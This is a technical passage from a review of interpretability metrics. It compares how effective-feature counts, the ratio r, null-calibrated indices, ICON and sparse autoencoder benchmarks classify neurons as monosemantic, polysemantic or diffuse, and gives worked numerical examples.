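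The composite gives its four parts equal weight, so a disconnected neuron, which has no effect on the output, would still get 0.75 if it scored perfectly on the other three parts. That is well above the average of about 0.51 for the ten real neurons. Reporting the effect on the output separately is safer.

### Counting features when the scores are noisy

Measured influences are rarely exactly zero. Suppose a neuron copies one binary feature and ignores 100 others, and a researcher compares its average activation with and without each feature on 2,500 random inputs. By chance, the differences for the ignored features will typically be about 0.02 in size. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the measured profile be one influence of 1 and 100 spurious ones of exactly 0.02.

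Four common ways of counting features give very different counts for this profile, where the correct count is 1, although they agree when all the non-zero influences are equal.

| Count | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero influences | Number of features with I > 0 | 101 |
| Exponential of the Shannon entropy | exp(−Σ p log p), where p = I / ΣI | 40.7 |
| Participation ratio | (ΣI)² / ΣI² | 8.65 |
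| Effective number of features | (ΣI²)² / ΣI⁴ | 1.08 |

The spurious influences add up to 2, twice the true one, so they dominate any count based on plain sums. The effective number is the participation ratio of the squared influences, which depends on the sums of their squares and fourth powers. For the spurious influences, those sums are only 0.04 and 0.000016, so squaring removes most of the noise.

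Squaring removes small real influences as readily as it removes noise. A neuron with true influences of 1 and 0.2 also has an effective number of 1.08, so N cannot distinguish one modest second feature from a hundred pieces of noise. With influences of 1 and 0.5, N is 1.47. If the rule classifies every neuron with N below 1.5 as monosemantic, it will include neurons whose second feature has up to 52% of the first one's influence, which some designers would call polysemantic.

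The entropy count is suited instead to estimating how many features a whole layer represents. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They run a sparse autoencoder on the layer, take each feature's share of the total activation as p, and divide the resulting count by the number of neurons. A result above 1 indicates superposition. In toy models with known features, the estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

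A layer's feature count does not determine the roles of its neurons. Suppose two neurons compute (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The layer has two features and two neurons, so there is no superposition, but each neuron depends equally on both features. Bereska and colleagues list such rotations as one of several causes of polysemantic neurons other than superposition.

### Which measure of concentration to use

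Statisticians and economists have long measured how concentrated a set of numbers is. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) compares 15 measures from signal processing and related fields, using six criteria explained in terms of wealth. One of the measures, κ₄, equals 1/N, so the paper's results apply directly to the effective number of features.

| Criterion | Requirement | κ₄ |
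|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving wealth from a richer person to a poorer one lowers concentration | Fails |
| Scaling | Multiplying everyone's wealth by the same factor changes nothing | Passes |
| Rising Tide | Giving everyone the same amount lowers concentration | Passes |
| Cloning | Adding an identical copy of the population changes nothing | Fails |
| Bill Gates | Once one person is rich enough, making that person richer raises concentration | Passes |
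| Babies | Adding people with no wealth raises concentration | Fails |

Only the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, satisfies all six criteria. Hurley and Rickard recommend it for measuring sparsity, but two of κ₄'s three failures are advantages when the aim is to count features. The count should double when a profile goes from two equal influences to four, which violates Cloning. Adding irrelevant features should not change the count, which violates Babies.

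The Gini index is unsuitable for this second case, for our purposes, because it depends on the total number of features. When n of m features have equal influence and the rest have none, the index is 1 − n/m. A monosemantic neuron in the four-feature network therefore scores 0.75, while a neuron with two equally influential features out of 100 scores 0.98, which wrongly suggests that its influence is more concentrated.

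The Robin Hood failure is odd. If 0.01 moves from the middle influence to the smallest in a profile of 2, 1 and 0.3, the profile becomes more even, so the count should rise, but N falls from 1.523 to 1.518. This happens because the transfer lowers the sum of squares, so the largest influence has a bigger share of that sum. Transfers between squared influences never cause this problem. Squares are a reasonable unit for a neuron that adds up independent features, because its squared correlation with each feature is that feature's share of the neuron's variance. The effect is too small to change many verdicts.

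Hurley and Rickard also warn that in a test with coefficients of 0 or 1, κ₄ barely rose as more coefficients became zero until nearly all were zero, then rose sharply. With k ones, κ₄ is 1/k, so going from 100 features to 50 raises it only from 0.01 to 0.02, while going from two to one raises it from 0.5 to 1. Its reciprocal N equals k, which falls steadily, so N is better to report than κ₄.

No formula can correct a badly chosen feature list. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" counts as polysemantic if the list has separate entries for river banks and financial banks, because the two influence it equally, but as monosemantic if the list has an entry for the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons that standard scores had flagged as polysemantic in language models. Among pairs of activating inputs containing words with several meanings, about 57% shared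 a word form, so much of the apparent mixing may have been a response to the word. A designer can avoid the ambiguity by fixing the list in advance, but a metric's classification still applies only relative to that list.

### The ratio r and its threshold

A simpler summary is the ratio that Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger used in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, with each feature presented alone at full strength:

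r = largest activation / (δ + sum of the positive activations)

The constant δ is 10⁻¹⁰ and only prevents division by zero for neurons that are never active. In the four-feature network, r is 1 for h₁ and h₄, 0.5 for h₂ and 0.25 for h₃.

The main task was to recover 512 features, of which about eight were present at a time, after a fixed random matrix had compressed them into 64 numbers. Many neurons in the trained networks had an r of exactly 1, producing a sharp spike in the distribution of r. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of these neurons, so the roles of a network's neurons could not be inferred from its performance.

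Jermyn and colleagues set a strict threshold of 0.999 for monosemantic neurons. A neuron's activations for all other features must add up to less than about 0.1% of its largest activation. With 511 other features, that is an average of about two millionths of the largest activation per feature. ReLU neurons can meet this threshold because they can output exactly zero. The monosemantic neurons in these networks had negative biases, which suppress weak inputs completely.

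Measured influence scores would almost never meet the threshold. The noisy neuron with 100 spurious influences has an r of 0.33, the same as a neuron with three equal features. Lowering the threshold enough to accept the noisy neuron would also let in neurons that are plainly polysemantic.

The choice of threshold matters only for neurons outside the spike. In one network with 1,024 neurons, a threshold of 0.999 gives 503 of the 512 features a single monosemantic neuron each, five features two, and four features none. Those four have neurons with an r between 0.9 and 0.999, so with a threshold of 0.9 every feature has a monosemantic neuron of its own. Jermyn and colleagues use the threshold mainly to follow trends across networks, for which its exact value matters less.

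Testing one feature at a time can also miss influences that appear only in combination. Consider this neuron:

h = ReLU(x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.6x₃ − 0.7)

The neuron's activation is 0.3 when only x₁ is present and zero when only x₂ or only x₃ is present, so r = 1. But when x₂ and x₃ are both present without x₁, the activation is 0.5, which is higher than for x₁ alone. Averaged over all combinations of the three features, the influences are 0.775, 0.425 and 0.425, and N is 2.17. Any neuron with a negative bias could behave like this, so a spike at r = 1 is weaker evidence than it looks when several features are usually present together.

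Like the profile, the ratio r does not measure a neuron's effect on the output. Jermyn and colleagues found a group of neurons between the monosemantic and polysemantic ones whose weights were so small that they contributed little to the output, and r does not show this. They also found that even their most monosemantic networks kept about 64 neurons that responded to a large share of the features. They call these neurons highly polysemantic, but most would count as diffuse here.

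A threshold can even create a false pattern. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) withdraws an earlier result about Mamba, a type of network for sequences. The earlier analysis found 251 polysemantic features in one early layer and 66 monosemantic ones in the last, which suggested that the network gradually separated its features. The paper attributes this pattern partly to sorting features into bins with a threshold and partly to a training set-up that leaked information. Without the leak, continuous measures were nearly the same in all six layers, and almost no features were monosemantic in any layer.

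### Marking the verdicts

Once a rule has turned every profile into a role, the tester compares the recovered roles with the planted ones. A three-by-three table shows which roles the procedure confuses. Suppose a network has 20 neurons of each kind and the procedure gives these results:

| Planted role | Recovered as monosemantic | Recovered as polysemantic | Recovered as diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|
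| Monosemantic | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Polysemantic | 5 | 14 | 1 |
| Diffuse | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The procedure assigns the correct role to 42 of the 60 neurons, or 70%. Recall is the share of neurons with a given planted role that the procedure labels correctly, and its values by row are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Precision is the share of neurons assigned a given role that actually have it, and its values by column are 0.75, 0.56 and 0.91. The procedure misses half of the diffuse neurons, but it is usually correct when it labels a neuron diffuse.

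Precision depends on how common each role is. Suppose the same procedure runs with the same error rates on a network with 900 monosemantic, 60 polysemantic and 40 diffuse neurons. Its overall accuracy rises to 87%, because it labels most monosemantic neurons correctly and they now dominate the network. Recall for polysemantic neurons is still 0.7, but precision falls from 0.56 to 0.28, because 90 monosemantic neurons are now mislabelled as polysemantic. A precision measured on a balanced synthetic network therefore does not apply to a network with a different mixture of roles.

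In the table, a neuron also counts as fully correct when the procedure gets its role right but its features wrong. If the procedure assigns x₂ and x₄ to h₂, the label "polysemantic" is correct, but only one of the two features is. Scoring the features separately gives a precision and a recall of 0.5 for this neuron.

Two other scores, rank correlation and cosine similarity, need no threshold. Rank correlation measures how well the metric orders the features by influence, but it ignores the size of the gaps between them. Suppose a neuron's true influences are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0, and a metric gives 1, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. The rank correlation is perfect, although the true effective number is 2.9 and the recovered one is 1.0. Cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of the two profiles, is only 0.66 and so reveals the error. Rank correlation is also a poor choice for monosemantic neurons,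 because nearly all their true influences are tied at zero and the metric's ordering of those features is noise.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which the comparison of circuit-discovery methods used, can be misleading when a role is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 neurons are diffuse, and a metric ranks 10 non-diffuse neurons above all of them. A random diffuse neuron still outranks a random non-diffuse one 99% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.99, even though none of the top 10 neurons is diffuse. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision as the list of top-ranked neurons grows, is about 0.33.

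This matches the label tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, in which the five metrics that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and intersection over union. Recall and AUROC, both popular, failed. They advise against relying on those two alone, and judging by the rare diffuse neurons, the same advice seems to apply to marking roles.

### Why a metric needs a null

Even a high score can be hard to interpret without a null, a comparison case that shows what scores a metric would produce if there were nothing to find. For example, if a researcher tests one neuron against 512 irrelevant features and accepts every correlation with p < 0.05, about 26 features will appear to influence it by chance.

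*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. With B copies, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If three copies match or beat the real network, p is 4/21, or 0.19.

The paper tries this on probes, using 100 random copies for each test. In the first test, probes were trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT.

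For parts of speech, only the middle layers do better than the random copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word at the input and remains after a pass through random layers. Unlike a comparison with guessing, a comparison with random copies discounts this information and so measures what training added.

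The control can also confirm a finding. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Probes on the input representations explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while trained layers raised it slightly above 45%, so the trained model was clearly ahead of its random copies by the final layers.

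A random network is a less obvious null for influence profiles than it seems, because its neurons do respond to features. If a neuron's weights for n features come from a normal distribution, the average of κ₄ is 3/(n + 2), which corresponds to an effective number of about (n + 2)/3. With 512 features, that is 171, so an effective number of 2 would be remarkable. With four features it is 2, so a random neuron would typically look polysemantic. That measurement would be correct, but it would not be evidence that training gave the neuron a role.

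The choice of null therefore depends on the question. Randomising the weights tests whether a role goes beyond what the architecture alone produces. Shuffling a feature's values across inputs breaks any link between the feature and the neuron, so it shows how large spurious influences are. The shuffled scores for the noisy neuron above would be about 0.02 in size, and a researcher could discard scores in that range before counting features. This would also discard real influences of the same size, mainly for diffuse neurons.

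### The Polysemanticity Index

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) built null comparisons into the index itself and applied it to channels of the image classifier ResNet-50. A channel is a set of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in an image.

For each channel, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most and used CLIP to turn each patch into a list of numbers. An algorithm then sorted the patches into two to five clusters. The index combines three scores:

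| Score | What it measures | Null |
|---|---|---|
| S | How well separated the clusters are | Rotate all the patches' numbers together at random |
| Q | How well the clusters match the images' class labels | Shuffle the cluster labels |
| D | How clearly one text description fits each cluster better than the next best | Use unrelated or shuffled descriptions |

Each score is converted into z, the number of standard deviations above its null average, and then into 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 0.5 at chance and approaches 1 for large z. The index is the product of the three converted scores, so it equals 0.5³ = 0.125 at chance.

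The multiplication is more lenient than the logical AND Gupta and Kumar describe, which would give a high value only to channels with evidence on all three scores. A channel at chance on one score and far above it on the other two gets nearly 0.5, more than the 0.39 for a channel one standard deviation above chance on all three.

The null for S has a more serious problem. Rotating a set of points preserves the distances between them, so the clusters remain and S should barely change. But Gupta and Kumar say that the rotation destroys the clusters, and they report that S alone separates real channels in the network's last stage from the null with an AUROC of 1.000, which should not happen with a pure rotation. Comparing each channel with 50 randomly chosen patches would be a more convincing null.

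The whole index had an AUROC of 0.987 in the last stage and 0.940 in the stage before it. These figures measure how well it separates real channels from randomised data, not how well it separates polysemantic channels from monosemantic ones. A high score is ambiguous because a channel that responds only to dogs could still have clusters for different breeds that match the class labels. A low score is also ambiguous, since both monosemantic and diffuse neurons may lack clear clusters.

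The rankings also depended heavily on the settings. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a rank correlation of only about 0.42 with the original ranking, and using 10 gave 0.21. Calculating D with a different text encoder also gave a correlation of about 0.21.

As a causal check, Gupta and Kumar took ten channels with high scores and replaced the most activating patch in an image with other patches. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, while a patch from the channel's other cluster lowered it. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. But a polysemantic channel should respond strongly to both clusters, so the drop counts against the claim that these channels are polysemantic at least as much as it supports the clusters. Running the same check on neurons with planted roles would show whether polysemantic neurons produce this drop.

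## Recovering single-feature and multi-feature neurons

The most direct test of an influence metric would use one network with planted monosemantic, polysemantic and diffuse neurons. Nobody seems to have published such a test on an artificial network. Existing studies cover parts of it, mostly the monosemantic and polysemantic neurons.

Researchers who propose a monosemanticity score often check it against evidence weaker than a known answer. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) tests its score on neurons labelled monosemantic by a probing method and on ten randomly chosen neurons. The score separates the two groups, but this only shows that it agrees with the probes. Gupta and Kumar illustrate their index with two channels of a trained network. The patches that activate one channel most strongly are split about evenly between two concepts, while the other channel responds to dog faces and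 correctly gets a lower score. But nobody knows the full role of either channel. The features in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* are known, but training determined the neurons' roles, and the paper infers those roles from the same activations it uses to compute its score.

### Simulated brain cells

The closest work to the missing test comes from neuroscience, where a cell that responds to several variables has "mixed selectivity". In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) developed a metric for recordings from mice and tested it on simulated cells with known roles. In their main simulation, each of 500 cells responds to exactly one of 20 behavioural variables. A cell fires more often while its variable is within a certain range, and each firing produces a glow that fades over a few seconds, as in real calcium fluorescence recordings.

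Their metric is based on mutual information, which measures any statistical dependence, whereas correlation measures only linear dependence. Suppose a variable is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and a cell fires only at 0. The variable completely determines whether the cell fires, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits, but the correlation is zero. When signals were strong and responses reliable, the metric found more than twice as many true links as correlation did, and 99% of the links it found were real.

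Only 6 to 13% of the links that ordinary significance tests found in these data were real, when random guessing would give 5%. Behaviour and fluorescence both change slowly, so two unrelated signals often drift together by chance, and a test that treats every time point as independent counts this as a link. Pospelov and colleagues instead shift one signal in time relative to the other. This keeps the slow drift in both signals but breaks any true link between them, so the shifted scores are a suitable null. Neighbouring words in a text are not independent either, so a metric that counts every word as a separate sample could report false links for the same reason.

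They also simulated cells with mixed selectivity, using behavioural variables that were independent of one another. When a cell's response was a simple combination of its variables, their metric had more than twice the F1 of the best generalised linear model, a standard type of regression. Neither method produced any false links. This is encouraging for polysemantic neurons, but independence between the variables makes the task easier, and the simulations included no diffuse cells.

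### Two hand-built networks for the same task

In *The Tangled Web They Weave* (November 2026), Michael Bleher set the weights of two small networks that each classify a point (x, y) by quadrant, with both coordinates between −3 and 3. The first hidden layer has monosemantic neurons in one network and polysemantic neurons in the other.

The monosemantic network starts with a neuron for each sign of each coordinate:

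n₁ = ReLU(x)  n₂ = ReLU(−x)  n₃ = ReLU(−y)  n₄ = ReLU(y)

The second hidden layer has a neuron for each quadrant. The one for the first quadrant, where x and y are both positive, is:

n₅ = ReLU(n₁ + n₄ − 1.25n₂ − 1.25n₃)

At the point (2, 1), the first-quadrant neuron, n₅, has a value of 3. The neuron for the fourth quadrant, where x is positive and y is negative, has a value of 2 − 1.25 = 0.75, and the other two are zero. The network outputs the quadrant whose neuron has the largest value, so it correctly outputs "first". It classified all 1,000 test points correctly.

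The polysemantic network has only three neurons in its first hidden layer, and each of them mixes the coordinates:

m₁ = ReLU(x + y)  m₂ = ReLU(−x + y)  m₃ = ReLU(−x − y)

In the second hidden layer, m₄, m₅ and m₆ copy these three values and stand for the first three quadrants. The fourth quadrant has no neuron of its own in the first layer, so the network recognises it by the other neurons' lack of activity:

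m₇ = ReLU(2 − m₁ − m₂ − m₃)

At (2, −1.5), m₁ is 0.5 and m₇ is 1.5, so the network correctly outputs "fourth". At (2, −0.5), m₁ is 1.5 and m₇ is 0.5, so it wrongly outputs "first". The network's accuracy is 86.6%, and every error involves the fourth quadrant.

Comparing averages is enough to tell the two first layers apart. If the points are spread evenly, n₁ is on average 1.5 higher when x is positive than when x is negative, and the sign of y makes no difference. Its effective number of features is therefore 1. For m₁, the signs of x and y each make a difference of 1.5, so the effective number is 2.

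n₅ depends equally on both signs, so the same comparison gives it an effective number of 2, even though it belongs to the "monosemantic" network. Like the orange detector in the colour counter, n₅ counts as monosemantic only under one choice of features, here quadrants.

Bleher wanted to identify polysemantic neurons without a list of features, using only the way neurons change together. The method has five steps:

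1. Choose 128 points that the network clearly assigns to the same quadrant.
2. Suppress one neuron by moving each point, as little as possible, until the neuron's activation reaches zero. Setting the activation to zero directly could create a combination of activations that no input produces.
3. Record how much every other neuron's activation changes.
4. Accept a link to another neuron if its typical change is larger than about 1% of its usual variation and is statistically significant, with a correction for the number of tests.
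5. Repeat this with several neurons suppressed together. If they affect a further neuron, and the method has already accepted all the smaller groups among these neurons, then together they form a larger group, called a simplex.

For example, suppressing n₁ moves the point (2, 1) to (0, 1). This lowers n₅ from 3 to 1, raises the neuron for the second quadrant from 0 to 1, and leaves n₄ unchanged. Suppressing n₅ moves the point down and to the left, which also lowers n₁ and n₄. The method therefore reports links from n₅ back to n₁ and n₄, although the network has no such connections. A link shows only that changing the input to suppress one neuron also changes the other, not that the first neuron acts on the second.

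Bleher expected polysemantic neurons to have many links, since suppressing one should disturb several features at once. But group membership did not identify these neurons. In the polysemantic network, m₇ belonged to 14 of the largest groups, while the six neurons designed to mix the coordinates belonged to between two and seven each. The size of the whole structure did not help either. The monosemantic network had 14 links and larger groups for every quadrant, while the polysemantic one had between 6 and 16, with an average of 9.5.

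The failure is less clear-cut than these counts suggest. Bleher points out that all three first-layer neurons inhibit m₇, so m₇ could count as polysemantic. The comparison of averages supports this reading because it shows that m₇ depends equally on the signs of x and y. By that standard, all seven hidden neurons are polysemantic, leaving no monosemantic neuron to compare them with. A better test would build both kinds of neuron into the same network.

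The method also misses an interaction that Bleher built in. n₅ works like a logical AND, since it stands for points where x and y are both positive. But the method tests n₁ and n₄ together only if it has already found a link between them, and it finds none because they depend on different coordinates. A large structure is also not evidence that training produced it. For the first architecture, five of the twelve structures from untrained networks with random weights were larger than the trained network's structure for the same quadrant.

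### How correlated features create false polysemanticity

In the quadrant task, the sign of x is independent of the sign of y, so comparing averages gives each sign's true effect. The effects of correlated features are harder to separate. Suppose a neuron copies x₁, and another feature, x₄, has the same value as x₁ in 90% of inputs. Each feature equals 1 in half of the inputs and 0 in the rest.

When x₄ is 1, the neuron's average activation is 0.9, and when x₄ is 0, it is 0.1. Comparing averages therefore gives x₄ a score of 0.8, while x₁ gets 1. The effective number of features is:

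(1² + 0.8²)² / (1⁴ + 0.8⁴) = 2.69 / 1.41 = 1.91

Switching x₄ on and off while keeping x₁ fixed does not change this neuron's activation, so the true influence of x₄ is 0 and the effective number is 1. Almost any reasonable rule would still classify the neuron as polysemantic.

Weaker correlations can also cause this mistake. If neurons count as monosemantic up to an effective number of 1.5, the neuron exceeds that limit once x₄ agrees with x₁ in about 76% of inputs. If three other features each agree with x₁ in 90% of inputs, the neuron's effective number is 3.8.

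More data does not help, because the 0.8 is an accurate measure of a real correlation. A shuffled null does not help either, because shuffling x₄ breaks its link with x₁ as well as with the neuron. The shuffled scores are therefore close to zero, and the 0.8 looks highly significant.

If the designer cannot intervene, the next best option is to compare inputs that have the same value of x₁. Among these, x₄ makes no difference to the activation. This works only if x₁ is on the list of features and there are enough inputs where x₁ and x₄ differ. If x₁ is missing from the list, x₄ is the only feature with a high score, and the neuron will appear monosemantic for a feature it does not depend on.

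Pospelov and colleagues encountered this problem in real recordings from 16 mice. Running, for example, coincides with high speed, so a cell that responds to one will usually appear to respond to the other. At first, 1,480 cells seemed to respond to more than one behavioural variable, with a cell counted separately in each session. After the researchers accounted for correlated variables, 868 remained. They conclude that these correlations explained 41.4% of the apparent mixed selectivity.

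Most of this drop came from rules the researchers had fixed in advance. One rule, for instance, assigns a cell to "freezing" instead of "rest", because a freezing mouse is also at rest. For 260 pairs of related variables that no rule covered, they checked whether the cell still carried information about each variable once the other was known. It did for both variables in 92.7% of these pairs. The 41.4% figure therefore depends heavily on which labels the researchers treated as near duplicates.

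They also used planted roles to estimate how many of the remaining cases were mistakes. They added simulated cells with exactly one true variable to the real behavioural data and ran the same analysis. The analysis still assigned two or more variables to 4.5% of these cells, compared with 11.2% of the real cells that responded to anything. So some real cells probably have mixed selectivity, but a sizeable part of the 11.2% could be error. Researchers could check language models in a similar way by adding artificial neurons with known roles to recorded activations.

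### ICON and seven other methods

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, August 2026) measured how much importance eight methods give to irrelevant but correlated features. The methods score a feature's importance for a whole layer instead of a single neuron. The networks are ordinary image classifiers with unknown wiring, but a simulator made the images, so the factors that produced each image are known.

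The simulator draws each image from 16 independent attributes, such as the colour or position of a shape. There are also 100 features and the outcome that the classifiers have to predict. Only 15 of the features affect the images. The other 85 cannot affect a network that sees only the images, so their true importance is zero. Sixty of these 85 have a correlation of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with one of the 15.

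For the features that do affect the images, the true importance of a feature z is the share of the layer's variance that comes from setting z to different values:

importance of z = Var(E[H | do(z)]) / Var(H)

Here H is the layer's activations, and do(z) means setting z without changing its causes or correlates. Suppose a layer has a single neuron that computes x₁ + 2x₂, where the two features are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. x₁ contributes a variance of 0.25 and x₂ contributes 1, so their importances are 0.2 and 0.8.

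The features that affect the images are independent, so Rane and colleagues could compare averages over the existing images and get the same answer as they would by making new images for each intervention. This definition ignores interactions, so, like the average signed ablation effect, it gives both inputs of an exclusive-or neuron a score of zero.

They rescaled each method's scores to add up to 1 and compared them with the true values using total variation distance:

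TVD = ½ Σ |true share − estimated share|

TVD is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if a method gives all the importance to the wrong features. In the earlier example with x₁ and x₄, the scores of 1 and 0.8 become shares of 0.56 and 0.44. The true shares are 1 and 0, so TVD is 0.44, the share assigned to the wrong feature.

ICON, the method that Rane and colleagues propose, first finds combinations of features that vary together with combinations of activations. Within each combination, it then ranks the features by weight and credits the top one with all the variance it can explain. It credits each later feature only with the additional variance that feature explains. When a neuron copies x₁, ICON therefore gives x₁ all the credit and x₄ none.

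This rule can also hide a real second feature. Suppose a neuron computes x₁ + x₄, and the two features still agree in 90% of inputs. They influence the neuron equally, but either one alone explains 90% of its variance, so ICON gives 0.9 to whichever comes first and 0.1 to the other.

The table compares the methods on these two neurons, assuming unlimited data. It lists only x₁ and x₄ as features, although ICON normally also includes the outcome. The two remaining methods are undefined for a single neuron. Both are versions of concept activation vectors, which find a direction in a layer for a feature and measure how moving along it affects the output.

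| Method | How it scores a feature | Scores of x₁ and x₄ if the neuron reads only x₁ | Scores if it reads both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | How well the activations predict the feature | 1 and 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Marginal R² | Variance that the feature explains alone | 1 and 0.64 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Shapley R² | Variance that the feature adds, averaged over all orders | 0.68 and 0.32 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
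| Partial R² | Variance that the feature adds when it comes last | 0.36 and 0 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Regression coefficients | Squared standardised coefficient, with all features in the regression | 1 and 0 | 0.28 and 0.28 |
| ICON | Variance that the feature adds after stronger features | 1 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 |

Only partial R² and the regression coefficients correctly represent both neurons. Linear probes, marginal R² and Shapley R² make the first neuron look polysemantic, while ICON makes the second look almost monosemantic. If ICON's shares replace the squared influences in the formula, the second neuron has an effective number of 1.22.

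The simulation mostly tests what ICON does well and only slightly tests this weakness. The 15 features that affect the images are independent, so no two of them have correlated effects on a layer. The outcome is an exception because two of the 15 features also influence it and it stands in for an image attribute that none of the methods can observe.

ICON did best in the last two hidden layers. Its typical TVD was 0.34 in the first of these and 0.22 in the second, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of the other methods. The comparison with probes and concept activation vectors is not entirely fair, because their scores are not shares of variance, so some of their error comes from the difference in scale.

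Linear probes assigned 8 to 12 times as much importance to irrelevant features with a correlation of 0.6 as to those with no correlation. The ratio was 8 to 16 for marginal R² and at most 1.2 for ICON. As the table would suggest, partial R² and the regression coefficients did not rise with correlation. But even with no correlation, they gave irrelevant features three to seven times as much importance as ICON did.

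The small sample probably explains this. Each method received 30 features and only 500 images, and regressions with many predictors are noisy when data are scarce. In the last hidden layer, partial R² needed about 5,000 images to match the error that ICON reached with about 250.

The result for the output is more relevant to scoring individual neurons, because the output is a single number. Partial R² had a TVD of 0.14 on the output, slightly better than ICON's 0.15. Ordinary regression may therefore be good enough for single neurons if the designer has a complete list of features, and unlike ICON, it does not tend to hide a correlated second feature.

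Rane and colleagues also tried to create a feature known to have no influence in real data. They trained a classifier of skin conditions on photographs with no visible microscope lens, then tested it on photographs to which they had added one. They added the lens more often to melanoma images than to others. As the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the share that linear probes attributed to the lens grew to as much as 12% in the last two layers. ICON's share stayed below 1%. For classifiers trained on images with the lens, ICON's share at the output rose to as much as 43%.

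The true value may not be exactly zero in the first of these tests, because a network can respond to something it never saw in training. Comparing the activations for each photograph with and without the lens would be a more direct check.

### Units learned by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions. Each direction belongs to an active candidate feature, or latent, and is weighted by that latent's value.

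Ideally, each latent would be monosemantic even if the layer's neurons are not. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this with artificial activations made from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time. The most common are active in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in about 0.05%. Many features are correlated, and some can be active only when a more general feature is, in the way that "golden retriever" requires "dog".

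There is no network behind these activations, so the answer key covers the features' directions and when they are active, but not what they do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several types of sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents each and scored them in three ways:

- **Explained variance** measures how well the autoencoder reproduces the activations.
- **Mean correlation coefficient (MCC)** pairs latents with features and averages the cosine similarity of their directions.
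- **F1** measures how well a latent's activity indicates whether its best-matching feature is present.

The best autoencoder F1 was about 0.88, from a Matryoshka autoencoder, which also has to reproduce the activations using only the first part of its list of latents. Logistic regression reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the regression received labels showing when each feature was present. Its score still shows that the activations contained enough information to identify these features almost perfectly, so the autoencoders had failed to isolate that information.

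When more latents were active at a time, the autoencoders detected their features more often but also gave more false alarms. No setting gave near-perfect results on both.

Matryoshka autoencoders had the best F1 and MCC despite reproducing the activations relatively poorly. Matching-pursuit autoencoders explained the most variance in the activations but had poor F1 and MCC. They choose latents one at a time, at each step picking the latent whose direction best fits what remains of the activation and subtracting its contribution.

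A small example shows how this can reproduce activations without finding the features. Take the three features that lie 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, and suppose that the autoencoder has learned four latents, which point right, left, up and down:

| Active feature | Its position | Latents chosen in two steps |
|---|---|---|
| One | (1, 0) | Right, 1 |
| Two | (−0.5, 0.87) | Up, 0.87, then left, 0.5 |
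| Three | (−0.5, −0.87) | Down, 0.87, then left, 0.5 |

The reconstruction is perfect, but the left latent is polysemantic, because it responds equally to features two and three.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of the same problem at full scale. They reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which forces the features to overlap more. As the overlap increased, explained variance rose for matching pursuit even though its F1 and MCC fell, while explained variance fell for the other autoencoders. They conclude that matching pursuit uses accidental overlaps between features to improve its reconstruction.

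Correlations between features had a smaller effect in the same direction. Stronger correlations raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1, which fits earlier findings that autoencoders merge correlated features into one latent. A merged latent responds to two features, so a metric that reports both is correct, whereas the polysemanticity reported for the neuron that copies x₁ is false. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the merged latent as a single feature of the original network. Having 4,096 latents for 16,384 features also encourages merging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose these numbers because autoencoders for language models are probably also too small to give every feature its own latent.

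### The right direction without the right role

Researchers often treat a latent as having recovered a feature if their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more. But a latent's direction only determines what it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Separate weights in the encoder determine when it is active.

A latent can have a cosine similarity of 1 with a feature and still fail to respond when that feature is present alone. Suppose the latent's activation is ReLU(s − 1.5), where s is the projection of the layer's activations onto the feature's direction. If the feature is present alone with a strength of 1, the latent stays at zero. If an overlapping feature raises s to 1.8, the latent's activation is 0.3.

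A forum post from July 2026 describes a small test that found many such cases. The author trained sparse autoencoders on a toy model of superposition, then activated each feature alone and changed the latents to check for the expected effects. Similarity of direction correlated at 0.66 with how specifically a latent affected the right feature, so it was informative but far from sufficient.

In a deliberately weak configuration, 22 features matched a latent by direction, but for 17 of them the matching latent was never active when the feature was present alone. One of these 17 pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.92. In the best configuration, this happened for 2 of the 22. The toy model is tiny and the weak configuration was meant to fail, so we can infer little about larger autoencoders from the 17 failures. The two failures in the best configuration are more worrying.

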